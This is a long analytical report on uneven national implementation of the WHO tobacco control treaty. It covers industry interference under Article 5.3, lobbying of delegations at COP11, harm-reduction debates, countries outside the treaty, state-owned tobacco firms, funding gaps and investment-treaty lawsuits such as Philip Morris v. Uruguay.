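Fooks and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of how far governments had carried out the guidelines. They collected official reports from 155 of the 179 countries and other parties then in the treaty, along with laws, codes of conduct and World Bank data on conflicts of interest. They scored 24 of the 34 specific recommendations, giving each party one point for every recommendation it had at least partly acted on by January 2015.

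On average, the parties had acted on about four of the 24 recommendations, or 16%. WHO's figures had looked much better because over two-thirds of reporting parties said in 2015 that they had taken some step. Fooks and colleagues found at least one relevant measure in even more countries, 128 of the 155, but most of these had only a few. Of the 128, 38% had acted on three recommendations or fewer, and only eight countries had acted on more than half.

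Governments mostly relied on general anti-corruption rules to keep the industry out of policymaking. They had adopted these rules for reasons unrelated to tobacco, and the rules had large gaps.

| Subject | What Fooks and colleagues found | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Industry help with drafting policy | 12 formal measures against it, 11 unwritten working practices and 7 one-off actions | Only 4 parties explicitly covered third parties, and 2 covered ministries other than health |
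| Jobs after leaving office | 27 parties imposed a waiting period | Fewer than half of these rules covered ministers |
| Gifts | 61 parties had general rules and 3 had rules on tobacco gifts | 27 of the general rules left out the head of state. Value limits ranged from US$8 in Croatia to ten times a minister's salary in Turkey |
| Political donations | 89 parties had general rules and 3 banned tobacco donations | Only 30 of the general rules prohibited donations to both parties and candidates |

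Most parties to the treaty did not regulate contacts with the industry at all, with the share ranging from 59% in the Americas to 89% in Africa. Where rules existed, they usually applied only to health officials, which left companies almost free to lobby other ministries instead, a tactic known as venue shopping. Latvia banned the industry from its state committee on restricting smoking in 2010, but someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked in the finance ministry's tax policy department. Norway's finance ministry used industry information on smuggling to set tobacco taxes, despite doubts about its accuracy.

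Companies could also act through third parties, since few governments required lobbyists or affiliated groups to disclose who paid them. Where officials no longer wanted their help against youth smoking, companies could offer help against smuggling instead. Unwritten practices for keeping the industry out of policymaking were also vulnerable, because a new government could drop them without changing any law.

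The score makes governments look better than they are because it counts partial action as action. But it surely misses some measures too, since many official reports were poor, only 15 of the 104 parties the researchers emailed answered, and unwritten practices are hard to find. It also excludes tax exemptions, incentives and state-owned companies, so it doesn't measure the rules most relevant to relocation.

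More fundamentally, Fooks and colleagues measured rules, not the industry's influence. They warn that partial rules may not reduce influence at all, because a company that loses access to junior officials can approach senior ones. Their data are also more than ten years old, and countries such as Botswana and Uganda have since passed laws with provisions on interference. Yet awareness remains patchy even in New Zealand, which has a strong record on smoking. Researchers who interviewed politicians, health experts and political journalists there found that the country had not fully implemented Article 5.3 and that some of the politicians did not know about its requirements (Almeida, 2026, *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying*).

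### The Interference Index

The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index is more recent and covers what governments and companies do as well as the rules. Its publishers, the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control in Bangkok and the industry watchdog STOP, both campaign against industry influence. Authors in each country, often from health groups, rate their government's conduct on questions that follow the Article 5.3 guidelines. The total runs up to 100, and a higher score means more interference. *Switzerland Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, an earlier report by Schürch, Moore Boffi and colleagues, had contributors from the Swiss Lung Association and the Swiss Cancer League and editorial advice from the centre in Bangkok.

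The 2025 edition covered 100 countries. Industry influence had grown in 46 of them and declined in just over 30, and only 18 had adopted new protections or strengthened existing ones, according to Swissinfo's *World fights nicotine addiction but Switzerland continues to drag feet*. Companies approached officials with charitable projects, paid trips to their facilities, and promises of investment and jobs. The recommendation against incentives should make the promises of investment less effective, but a government can be swayed by them without granting any incentive.

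Switzerland scored 96 points, up from 92 in 2021, and ranked ahead of only the Dominican Republic. The monitoring group Lobbywatch counts around 30 members of the Swiss parliament with direct or indirect ties to the industry. Two parties took money from Philip Morris International during the 2023 election, which is legal in Switzerland, as are the parliamentary ties. In its Swiss country report, Global Tobacco Index (2025) calls the country's failure to ratify the FCTC a key reason for the industry's freedom.

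Ratification would give Swiss campaigners a legal argument, but the scores can't show how much difference it would make. Japan is a party to the treaty, yet it had the third-worst rating in an earlier edition reproduced by The Union, an international lung health organisation. A country may also stay outside the treaty because its tobacco industry is already powerful, so industry influence may be a cause of the failure to ratify as well as a result of it.

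The scores also cover only conduct that leaves some public trace, so a country that publishes its officials' meetings may look worse than one that hides them. Health campaigners, who want stricter rules, help with the rating, and raters in different countries may judge similar conduct differently. A high score reflects contact and favours, but it does not establish that a law would have been stronger without them. The index is most useful for the specific incidents it documents, and a change of a few points means little.

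It does report that Philip Morris International regularly pays for policymakers from other countries to visit the company's research centre in Neuchâtel. This matters for relocation because the company can lobby officials of FCTC parties in Switzerland, which is not a party. The guidelines advise against accepting services from the industry, so the officials' own governments should forbid these trips, but Switzerland has no treaty duty to stop the invitations.

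Tobacco companies can also lobby in one jurisdiction against the laws of another. Noventa Grados' *Tabacaleras buscan vulnerar políticas públicas de salud en México* (2026) reports on a study by the French group Contre-Feu and STOP, which counted 49 tobacco lobby organisations that spent €14 million a year in the European Union and held 257 meetings with its policymakers. The industry attacked Mexico's ban on heated tobacco products as a trade barrier and, according to STOP, tried to get the EU to use its diplomatic power against such laws. American tobacco companies had similarly used their government to open South Korea's market in the 1980s.

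Contre-Feu accuses the European Commission of breaching the FCTC, or at least of failing to apply it properly. The guidelines support the complaint, because meetings about Mexico's laws are hardly necessary for regulating tobacco in Europe. Article 5.3 itself gives weaker support, because it obliges parties to protect "their" public health policies, which most naturally means their own. A party that helps a company attack another country's health law may therefore not be in breach, which is a serious gap in a treaty meant to deal with a global industry.

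### Interference at COP11

The eleventh COP session (COP11) met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. Four weeks earlier, the treaty's secretariat warned governments that the industry was intensifying its efforts to influence the meeting. *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025) describes attempts to place sympathetic people on national delegations and to gain observer status. It also describes misleading research, front groups that pose as trade, science or consumer bodies, and pressure on finance and trade ministries through claims about jobs and taxes. The secretariat asked governments to keep people with industry links off their delegations and to refuse industry funding for them. It credited the evidence to civil society groups and did not claim to have investigated the cases itself.

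During the meeting, a delegate from an EU country told the news site Euractiv that the industry had probably briefed many delegations, because they were using the same arguments, "sometimes word for word". Swissinfo reports that several small countries had argued from the first day that newer products reduce the risks of smoking.

The delegate was anonymous and was drawing an inference, and the identical wording could also have come from material that circulated openly. In the week before the meeting, Clive Bates, a British advocate of less harmful nicotine products, sent delegates a "survival guide" of seven documents with alternative policy material. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a catalogue by researchers at the University of Bath, notes that several, but not all, of the experts quoted in the guide had industry links that the guide did not disclose.

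The evidence from Honduras is stronger because it comes from the government itself. The foreign ministry called a meeting with the private sector to coordinate the country's position at COP11. British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Philip Morris's regional subsidiary attended, and the government announced on an official web page that it would receive contributions from business by 20 September. Letting a cigarette company help write a country's negotiating position is a clear example of what the guidelines advise against. Honduras has also had a law against partnerships with the industry since 2010.

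The Philippines also had detailed rules, which its civil service adopted in 2010 to discourage unmediated contact with the industry. Yet Judith Mackay, one of the treaty's architects, described the country's delegation to the previous COP, in Panama in 2024, as "stacked with pro-industry people" in The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations*. Before COP11, former cabinet secretaries appealed to the government to protect the delegation, but Cruz (2025) reports in *‘Tobacco industry-friendly’ officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* that it ignored them.

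Both cases suggest that a government can restrict its officials' conduct at home and still take the industry's side abroad. The guidelines exclude people who work for the industry or for groups that promote its interests, but not an agriculture official who sincerely believes that tobacco is good for the country. A declaration of interests would not reveal that belief either, because the official has no interests to declare.

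Lobbying focused particularly on smaller states. The World Vapers' Alliance, which reportedly has industry funding, placed articles in newspapers in Barbados and in Trinidad and Tobago. The articles, one of them a paid advertorial, urged the two governments to champion less harmful products at the COP. In Panama, Saint Kitts and Nevis had already proposed a working group on the subject. A small delegation has as much say as a large one, and where the COP works by consensus, a few objections can hold up a decision.

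Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a health organisation in STOP, called the composition of the delegations "a bit out of control", according to Tobacco Reporter's *HPW Says ‘Industry Interference’ Stalled COP Decisions*. Interference and the stand-offs between governments that Sassmannshausen describes probably both contributed to the postponement of two agenda items to 2027. Nobody outside the delegations can say how they would have voted without the lobbying.

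The rule has worked better when the COP had to decide about one identifiable body. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, applied for observer status in 2012 after taking money from Philip Morris International, which favoured a tracking system relevant to the new Protocol. The COP's officers looked into the link and the parties rejected the application, according to Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP*.

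### Growers, consumers and less harmful products

Tobacco growers object that the COP makes decisions about their livelihoods without hearing from them. An industry union counts 138,000 tobacco farmers in Brazil alone. Saturnino Distor, head of the Philippine Tobacco Growers Association, wants his government to consult farmers before it agrees to new proposals at the next COP. He argues that policies designed for richer countries may not suit the Philippines, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Philippine Growers Want Interests Protected at WHO Treaty Talks* (2026).

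The growers have at least one good example. In 2012 the COP received proposals to restrict the seasons and the area for growing tobacco, end technical support for farmers and ban minimum prices. The International Tobacco Growers' Association's *COP11 Daily Bulletin 19th November* blames them on the drafters' lack of agricultural expertise and recalls that the COP sent them back for wider consultation. The association is not neutral. Tobacco Tactics describes it as a front group that the major cigarette manufacturers set up and run, and Distor's association is a member. Even so, an official who had never spoken to a tobacco farmer could well draft a bad rule about farming.

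ITGA's *COP11 Daily Bulletin 20th November* also raises a legal objection, citing a law firm's opinion that Article 5.3 concerns national policymaking and was never meant to decide who may attend international negotiations. The article's text is compatible with that view, since it refers to the parties' own policies. However, the guidelines explicitly cover COP delegations. The parties are also free to decide whom they admit to their own meetings, so the industry has no right to attend even if the law firm is right about Article 5.3.

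Consumer groups have a stronger complaint when they take no industry money. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates (CAPHRA) says it takes none. It promotes *harm reduction*, which here means helping smokers who do not quit to switch to products such as e-cigarettes, heated tobacco or nicotine pouches. CAPHRA (2026) accuses the treaty's secretariat of dismissing all evidence for this approach as industry interference.

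The COP's language gives the accusation some support. *Government leaders open critical meeting to combat the global tobacco epidemic* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025) shows that the COP11 agenda item referred to the industry's "narrative on 'harm reduction'", although Article 1 of the treaty includes harm reduction strategies in its definition of tobacco control. A cigarette company's approval does not make a finding about e-cigarettes false. Article 5.3 is a rule about interests, and officials misuse it if they use it to judge whether evidence is true.

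But CAPHRA's own evidence needs the same scrutiny. The group credits heated tobacco with halving adult smoking in Japan since 2003, but these products did not go on sale there until the mid-2010s, so they cannot explain the earlier part of the fall. Studies comparing smokers who switched with similar smokers who did not would be much more informative than national trends. Companies can supply data for such studies without helping to write the resulting policy.

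Defenders of the exclusion answer that the industry's conflict of interest is structural. Génération Sans Tabac's *COP11*, from a French anti-smoking campaign, argues that manufacturers whose products kill millions cannot help design policies meant to reduce those deaths. It also denies that the sessions are held behind closed doors. NGOs took part as observers, and journalists could apply for accreditation. Reina Roa, the COP's president, said the industry gives information "from its own commercial perspective". The World Heart Federation's *Rejecting Harmful Narratives*, a statement to COP11, cites the industry's long record of interfering in science as well as policy.

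The record justifies excluding tobacco companies, and the people they pay, from drafting and delegations. It also justifies suspicion of groups that claim to speak for others. The Consumer Choice Center, for example, has taken tobacco money and has set up and funded the World Vapers' Alliance. A government that met both groups might think it had heard from two independent consumer groups.

Growers also have more access to policymaking than they say. SindiTabaco, the Brazilian industry union, could not enter the COP sessions, but it attended a meeting of the national commission on the FCTC in September 2025 and met Brazil's ambassador several times in Geneva. The guidelines permit public hearings and do not prevent a ministry from asking farmers what they would need to switch crops.

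The case for exclusion is weakest for farmers and consumers without industry ties. They have less of a conflict of interest than cigarette companies, or none, although farmers do depend on cigarette makers to buy their crop. Admitting them after full disclosure of their funding would do the treaty little harm, and the COP already requires declarations from everyone who attends.

### Are the climate talks a better model?

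Benjamin Dessart, head of external affairs at Universal Corporation, makes a broader case for admitting the industry itself. Universal supplies tobacco leaf to cigarette makers, so it loses business when people smoke less. In September 2026 he told the Global Tobacco and Nicotine Forum, an annual industry-funded event, that the UN climate convention works better because it is open to business and the public. Article 6 of that convention calls for public participation, while governments have interpreted Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty more and more strictly.

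Dessart supported his criticism of the FCTC with a regression, a statistical test of whether two quantities move together. Tobacco Reporter's *GTNF Keynote Challenges Tobacco Control’s Approach* (2026) reports that he compared how fully 48 European countries had implemented the treaty with how much their tobacco use changed between 2000 and 2025. Differences in implementation accounted for only 2% of the variation in the change in tobacco use (R-squared = 0.02). If there were no relationship, chance would still produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time (p = 0.32).

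The two figures are consistent with each other, but they show much less than Dessart's argument requires. With 48 countries, a result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the R-squared reaches about 0.08. If implementation accounted for 5% of the differences, the test would miss it more often than not. The period also begins five years before the treaty entered into force. Many European countries share EU tobacco laws, so their implementation may differ too little for its effects to show.

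A simple comparison of this kind also doesn't account for why or when governments act. A country may adopt stricter measures because smoking remains high, which would hide their benefit. A country that restricted tobacco early may have had much of its decline in smoking before 2000. Dessart would need to allow for each country's starting level, income and taxes, and check whether tobacco use changed after particular measures took effect.

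Even a flawless version of this regression would not support Dessart's main argument, because it tests whether implementing the whole treaty is associated with less tobacco use. It does not test Article 5.3 separately or compare governments that consult the industry with governments that don't. Dessart cites the United States as a non-party that engages with the industry, but its tobacco use fell by 23.4%, the smallest decline among the five countries he names. The other four, the United Kingdom, Austria, Sweden and Norway, are all parties, and their declines ranged from 25.9% to 33%. Five hand-picked countries can't settle the question, but these figures run against his argument.

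The climate talks are also a doubtful model because many campaigners want governments to exclude fossil fuel companies from them too, as Efficacy News' *Experts Call for Big Tobacco and Big Polluters to Be Barred* reports. Urai (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, finds that both the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have obstructed policy and cast doubt on the harm they cause. Many universities still accept fossil fuel partnerships if these help the shift to clean energy.

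That reason for treating the two industries differently is partly convincing. An energy company can in principle make its money from wind power, and governments may need its engineers to replace oil and gas. Cigarette makers now claim something similar when they promote e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. If a company gave up cigarettes altogether, the premise of an irreconcilable conflict would need to be reconsidered. But Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco still sell cigarettes, and as long as they do, they profit from weak cigarette rules whatever else they sell.

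## Why do countries carry out the treaty so unevenly?

Lobbying only partly explains why parties to the treaty fall short of their commitments. Some governments have not joined the treaty, own a cigarette company or depend on tobacco crops, while others lack inspectors or fear lawsuits. Companies can still move to countries where any of these reasons keeps the rules weak.

### Which measures have spread

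Every party must report regularly on what it has done. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025) summarises the reports of 129 of the 183 parties, about 70%. China is among the 54 that did not report. The parties that did report were describing their own conduct. The secretariat also changed the questionnaire for 2025, so most of the answers cannot show whether a country has improved.

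WHO keeps a separate count that includes non-parties. It covers the six measures in WHO's MPOWER package: monitoring tobacco use, smoke-free places, help with quitting, warnings, advertising bans and taxes. A country counts only if its measure meets WHO's best-practice standard, which can be stricter than the treaty. For example, WHO looks for large picture warnings, while the treaty accepts text. The table combines the secretariat's figures with those in PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a summary of WHO's latest report on the tobacco epidemic.

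| Subject | How far it has spread | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to minors (Article 16) | 125 parties ban them | Parties' reports |
| Picture warnings (Article 11) | 110 countries, up from 9 in 2007 | WHO |
| Smoke-free places (Article 8) | 79 countries, with a third of the world's people | WHO |
| Advertising (Article 13) | 68 countries, with just over a quarter of the world's people | WHO |
| Quitting (Article 14) | A third of the world's people have access to services with their costs covered | WHO |
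| Tax (Article 6) | 134 countries have failed to make cigarettes less affordable, and only 3 have raised taxes to best practice since 2022 | WHO |
| Contacts with the industry (Article 5.3) | 44% of reporting parties limit them | Parties' reports |
| Alternatives to tobacco growing (Article 17) | 12% of reporting parties that grow tobacco promote them | Parties' reports |
| Liability (Article 19) | 13 parties report any legal action against the industry | Parties' reports |

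The measures that cost governments least have spread furthest. Manufacturers pay to print health warnings, and an official can check them by looking at a pack. A smoking ban needs inspectors who visit bars at night, and help with quitting needs clinics and medicines. Cost doesn't explain why tax increases have spread less, since they raise money, but the treaty's wording is weakest on tax, and finance ministries make the decision.

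The uneven adoption of advertising bans is harder to explain. The treaty gave parties a firm duty to ban advertising and a five-year deadline, but firm wording alone was clearly not enough, since only 68 countries have a ban that meets WHO's standard. Only 26 of the reporting parties cited the exception for constitutional limits, and 21 of those restricted all forms of advertising instead.

Some parties must be in open breach of the treaty. More than 30 countries require no health warning on cigarettes. Only about 13 of the 195 countries in WHO's totals are outside the treaty, so at least 17 of the countries without required warnings are parties. The three-year deadline for requiring them passed long ago for nearly all of these parties.

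A country's wealth does not reliably predict whether it acts. Only Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Türkiye have the full MPOWER package. Ethiopia, Jordan, Ireland and New Zealand are each one measure short, and 40 countries have no measure at best-practice level.

Progress has also slowed in the past few years, according to a study by the campaign group ASH Canada described in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping* (Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025). Three parties told the secretariat that they had cut taxes: Georgia on snuff, New Zealand on heated tobacco and Sweden on snus, a moist oral tobacco. None of these cuts applied to cigarettes, and some governments may want less harmful products to be cheaper, so the cuts are not necessarily a retreat.

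### Three countries outside the treaty

Switzerland signed the FCTC in June 2004 but has never ratified it. Japan Tobacco International has its headquarters in Geneva, and Philip Morris International has its main operations centre in Lausanne. Swiss governments usually ratify a treaty only once national law already meets its terms, and for years parliament rejected the advertising limits needed to meet them. In February 2022 voters overruled the government and parliament and approved, by about 57%, a ban on tobacco advertising that reaches children and young people. This ban is still narrower than the full ban in Article 13.

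A government can ratify the FCTC and then do nothing, so the list of members does not show which countries have strong rules. Switzerland is not on the list because it takes the obligation seriously enough to wait before ratifying, though its tobacco law is weak for a rich country.

The United States signed the treaty in May 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority. American law presents some obstacles. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down picture warnings, ruling that they violated the companies' freedom of speech. But the treaty does not require pictures, and its article on advertising allows for constitutional limits. The larger obstacle is probably political, since a president would have to put much effort into a treaty that tobacco-growing states and a rich industry oppose.

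Indonesia took part in the negotiations but never signed the treaty. In March 2005, weeks after it took effect, Philip Morris International announced that it would buy Sampoerna, a large Indonesian maker of clove cigarettes, for about US$5 billion. British American Tobacco bought a smaller Indonesian producer, Bentoel, in 2009.

Indonesia had more than 200 million people and most of its men smoked, so it would have attracted a cigarette company even without the treaty, although the timing of the Sampoerna purchase makes it look like relocation in response. The purchase by itself added no smokers, because it transferred existing factories and customers to a new owner. But it gave a powerful foreign company a large investment to protect from Indonesian tobacco control.

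Indonesia has nevertheless tightened its rules without joining the treaty. PAHO lists it among six countries that have adopted strong smoke-free laws since 2022. In June 2026, the health ministry was drafting new rules on packs and warnings, according to Antara News' *Indonesia plans plain packaging for cigarettes and vapes* (2026). Tobacco Reporter's *Indonesia Considers Cigarette Excise Increase* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, advised Indonesia in November 2026 to raise its excise duties. These make up 61.6% of the retail price, below the 70% benchmark for excise. WHO's better-known figure of 75% counts all taxes. The customs directorate said it was ready to raise the duties but gave no figure for 2027.

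If Indonesia carries out these plans, it will have stricter packaging rules than most parties to the treaty. A government can act without joining, but its health minister has one less argument to use against colleagues, and other governments have no treaty commitment to hold Indonesia to if the plans fail.

### A state that sells cigarettes

China joined the treaty in 2005, and its government owns the world's largest cigarette company, China National Tobacco Corporation. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* puts the company's share of global cigarette sales at 46%. GSTHR promotes less harmful nicotine products and has received funding linked to the tobacco industry, but it has little reason to exaggerate this figure.

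The China National Tobacco Corporation and the country's tobacco regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, are in practice one organisation with two names. The regulator licenses sellers, helps write the rules on warnings and, since 2022, has also regulated e-cigarettes. Packs in mainland China still carry text warnings without pictures. Until 2018, the industry ministry, which oversees the monopoly, also led the group of ministries responsible for carrying out the FCTC. The National Health Commission then took over, but the monopoly remained in the group.

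The guidelines on Article 5.3 advise governments to treat a state tobacco company like any other tobacco company, and no other would have a seat in such a group. Removing the state company from the group would have a limited effect, however, because the finance ministry has its own reason to protect sales. The monopoly's taxes and profits bring in roughly 7% of the government's general revenue.

China also pays the largest share of the treaty's membership dues. WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Payment of Assessed Contributions and measures to reduce Parties in arrears* (2025) puts its bill for 2024–2025 at US$1.74 million, about a fifth of the total. As of April 2025, China had not yet paid this bill, but it had paid all its earlier ones. Nothing in the accounts suggests that China uses this money as leverage, but the secretariat depends on it and so has a reason to be careful in criticising China.

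The governments of Thailand, Vietnam, Egypt and Iran also have full or large holdings in tobacco. *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026), a synthesis of interviews with six tobacco control advocates, argues that transparency rules cannot solve the problem in Thailand and Iran because the conflict of interest lies inside the state. Six advocates are a small and partial sample, but China fits the paper's argument. Thailand fits less well. A determined health ministry can sometimes overcome the state's interest in sales, and in 2019 Thailand became the first Asian country to require plain packs, even though the state still owned its cigarette maker.

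### Countries that grow the leaf

Malawi earns roughly half of its export income from tobacco. During the treaty negotiations, Philip Morris and other manufacturers cultivated the governments of Malawi and Japan as allies that might weaken the text, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Malawi then stayed out of the treaty for almost two decades before joining in 2023.

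Staying out of the treaty seems to have done little to protect Malawi's farmers. Malawi exports nearly all its leaf, so a domestic ban on cigarette advertising would have almost no effect on their income. They lose income when people smoke less in Europe or China, and that happens whether or not Malawi is a party. The treaty does not limit cultivation either. The fear of tobacco control in growing countries therefore has more to do with politics than with what the treaty requires. An agriculture minister can present any tobacco law as an attack on farmers, and companies that buy the crop can encourage this.

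Zimbabwe shows how little treaty membership restricts tobacco growing. It joined at the end of 2014, when its annual crop was a little over 200 million kilograms. By 2025 the crop had reached about 350 million, and this increase did not breach the treaty. Malawi and Zimbabwe have told the WHO FCTC Secretariat that they recently set up, reorganised or revived committees that bring several ministries together on tobacco control, but this is an early step.

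Farmers would have less reason to resist the treaty if they had help switching to other crops. More than half of the reporting parties grow tobacco, but only 12% of those, perhaps nine countries, have programmes to help farmers switch. Greek farmers can draw on European Union funds to do so, and Kenya supports farmers who leave tobacco, but Malawi has no comparable source of money.

Tobacco revenue can also give health officials conflicting interests. At COP10 in Panama in 2024, the Philippine delegation defended its position by citing farmers' livelihoods and the tobacco taxes that help pay for health care, according to a November 2026 account in Tobacco Reporter. High cigarette taxes are good tobacco control, but when hospital budgets depend on them, even health officials have a reason to worry if sales fall quickly.

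### Money and staff

In their 2025 reports, 88 of the 129 parties named a lack of staff as a barrier, 87 named a lack of money, and 66 named interference by the industry. Half of those 66 called interference their main barrier.

The COP's 2025 decision on funding, *Mobilization by Parties of sustainable resources for tobacco control*, describes these answers differently. Its preamble refers to the paragraph with these figures but describes money as a secondary barrier, behind staff and interference. The paragraph does not support this, because money came second, one party behind the most common answer and well ahead of interference. A COP that treats money as secondary has less reason to ask rich countries for more. The decision urges parties only "to consider voluntarily scaling up" their international support and calls domestic funding the core strategy.

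Estimates of the funding gap vary too widely to serve as a basis for a budget. A 2023 analysis by the treaty's secretariat, which WHO summarises, found that about US$1.2 billion was available for tobacco control and that full implementation would take US$9.6 billion a year, leaving a gap of US$8.4 billion. GATC's *Options for sustainable funding mechanisms for FCTC implementation* (2025) uses an older estimate of the gap, US$27.4 billion. The COP has asked for a new report on the gap in time for its 2027 session.

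Foreign aid covers very little of the gap on either estimate. Donors gave about US$66.2 million for tobacco control in 2019, according to Health Policy Watch's *New investment funds of 75 million will support tobacco control measures*. That is less than 1% of the lower estimate. The treaty's expert centres helped 95 parties in 2024, but the secretariat knows of no specific projects since 2020 in which developing countries helped one another.

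Many countries could reasonably fund tobacco control themselves, because a government that taxes cigarettes usually collects far more than a tobacco control programme costs. If programmes in those countries are short of money, it is because the finance ministry has chosen not to provide it. A very poor country has less choice when the same few officials handle tobacco, alcohol and diet, and a new post for tobacco means one fewer for malaria.

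The arrears in membership dues suggest that governments are often shorter of staff and attention than of money. Parties owed US$4.6 million in April 2025, but US$3.6 million of that was for the current two-year period, and large payers such as China and France owed much of it. Many of the old debts are tiny. The Central African Republic had paid nothing since 2006 and owed US$1,153 in total. No party in arrears had submitted a payment plan. In November 2025 the COP barred parties in arrears from sitting on its governing bureau or chairing its working groups, a penalty that will mostly fall on small and poor states.

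The dues have not grown, even before adjusting for inflation. The WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties set them at US$8.8 million for 2026–2027, the same as in the two previous periods and slightly less than in 2014–2015.

### Lawsuits

A government with the money and the will to act may still hesitate if a company threatens to sue. Philip Morris brought the two best-known cases under investment treaties, which let a foreign company claim compensation from a state before a panel of arbitrators.

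In 2010 Philip Morris challenged two Uruguayan rules. One required picture warnings on 80% of the front and back of each pack. The other limited each brand to one variety, so that a company could not suggest that a gold or blue version was safer than the red one. Philip Morris had to withdraw about half of its varieties in the country. It argued that Uruguay had in effect taken its trademarks and treated it unfairly, and claimed more than US$22 million.

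The tribunal rejected the whole claim in July 2016, holding that the rules were a legitimate use of a state's power to protect health. It took the FCTC as support for the rules being reasonable, because Uruguay was carrying out international obligations. The treaty also reduced the proof Uruguay needed, since a small country with limited resources could rely on evidence gathered under the FCTC instead of repeating the research. One of the three arbitrators dissented on the one-variety rule, partly because the FCTC did not call for it. This suggests that a government is safer in court when it does what the treaty or its guidelines describe than when it goes further.

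Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's tobacco laws under Uruguay's investment treaty with Switzerland, which is not a party to the FCTC and where two of the claimants were based. A company based in a country outside the FCTC can therefore use that country's investment treaties to challenge the tobacco laws of a party. The FCTC has no provision on this use of other treaties.

Philip Morris tried something similar against Australia, the first country to require plain packs, which carry no logos or brand colours. Australia announced the policy in April 2010. In February 2011 Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which then sued under an investment agreement between Hong Kong and Australia. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim. It found that the company had abused its rights by restructuring in order to sue over a dispute it could already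 foresee. The FCTC played no part in that reasoning, because the tribunal never considered whether plain packs were justified.

The transfer was itself a kind of relocation. It moved ownership on paper to a place with more useful legal protection, while the factories and customers stayed where they were. The company lost because it made the transfer too late. If it had already owned the Australian business through Hong Kong for ten years, the tribunal would have had to rule on the law itself.

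States can also sue one another at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia argued that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary and interfered with trademarks without justification. Ukraine began a similar case and dropped it. Tobacco companies helped some of these governments pay their legal costs. A WTO panel rejected the complaints in June 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020.

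The panel cited the FCTC guidelines, which recommend that parties consider plain packs, as evidence that Australia was following an emerging international health policy. Although the guidelines helped Australia win, they did not decide the case, because the panel declined to treat them as the kind of international standard that makes a measure presumptively lawful under trade rules. Three of the four governments that pursued their complaints to a ruling were not parties to the FCTC, so wider membership might have reduced the number of complainants, though the fourth, Honduras, complained despite being a party.

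The companies lost in court but delayed some tobacco rules. The Uruguayan government considered loosening its rules in 2010 but stood firm after protests at home and an offer of help from Bloomberg Philanthropies. New Zealand announced plain packs in 2013 but waited to see how the Australian cases went, and passed its law only in 2016. Namibia adopted a tobacco law in 2010, but The New York Times reported in December 2013 that the government had not yet carried out any of the law's major provisions because it had received many legal warnings from the industry and feared an expensive case.

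A legal threat works even when the claim is weak because the case is expensive to fight. Philip Morris spent about US$17 million on the Uruguayan case and Uruguay about US$10 million, of which the tribunal made the company repay US$7 million. Together they spent more than the treaty secretariat's whole budget for 2024–2025, which GSTHR gives as US$19.5 million. A company that spends US$17 million to claim US$22 million probably wants more than the damages. Even if it loses, it can recoup its spending if the case delays similar laws in several other countries.

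The threat has since weakened. PAHO counts 25 countries with plain packaging, including recent adopters such as Côte d'Ivoire, Georgia, Laos and Oman. The rulings are only one possible reason, but governments of that size are unlikely to have wanted to go first. Indonesia, which once challenged Australia's plain packaging at the WTO, is now working on its own packaging rules.

### Decisions by consensus

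The COP could in principle make the common rules more precise. The treaty allows it to adopt protocols and amendments by a three-quarters vote if all efforts at consensus fail. In practice the parties seek consensus, which a few delegations can block.

In November 2025, COP11 carried two unfinished items over to COP12, which will meet in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027. The Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025) lists them as regulating and disclosing what tobacco products contain, and responding to the industry's arguments about harm reduction.

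A working group dealt with the item on contents until the COP suspended the group's mandate. According to WHO FCTC, COP9 deferred the matter in 2021 and the parties could not agree at COP10. With the latest postponement, parties will have waited at least six years for a decision. In the meantime, Sassmannshausen reports, they settled for an informal group under WHO's guidance, which has less authority than a working group.

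On harm reduction, Brazil proposed a text that encouraged parties to do more against nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed one closer to the industry's view. The parties debated for many hours without reaching agreement. Brazil pays about a thousand times as much in dues as Saint Kitts and Nevis, but that gave its draft no advantage.

The decisions that parties do adopt tend to be mild. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) lists fourteen decisions from COP11, nine of which concern procedure, elections, observers, dues or the budget. One of the other five covers measures that go beyond the treaty, such as bans on sales to everyone born after a certain year, but it only invites parties to note and consider them.

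Countries can ban advertising or raise taxes without the COP's permission, so its need for consensus cannot be the main cause of uneven practice. Consensus matters more for products that the negotiators did not foresee. Without an agreed position on e-cigarettes or nicotine pouches, each country writes its own rules, and companies can again choose between strict and lenient markets.

The COP planned a voluntary system in which governments would review each other's implementation and offer support. The system never started because too few parties expressed interest.

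### The American exit from WHO

The United States formally left WHO on 22 January 2026 and stopped funding it, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet*. This has no direct effect on the FCTC because the United States was never a party to the treaty, so it paid no dues and had no vote at the COP.

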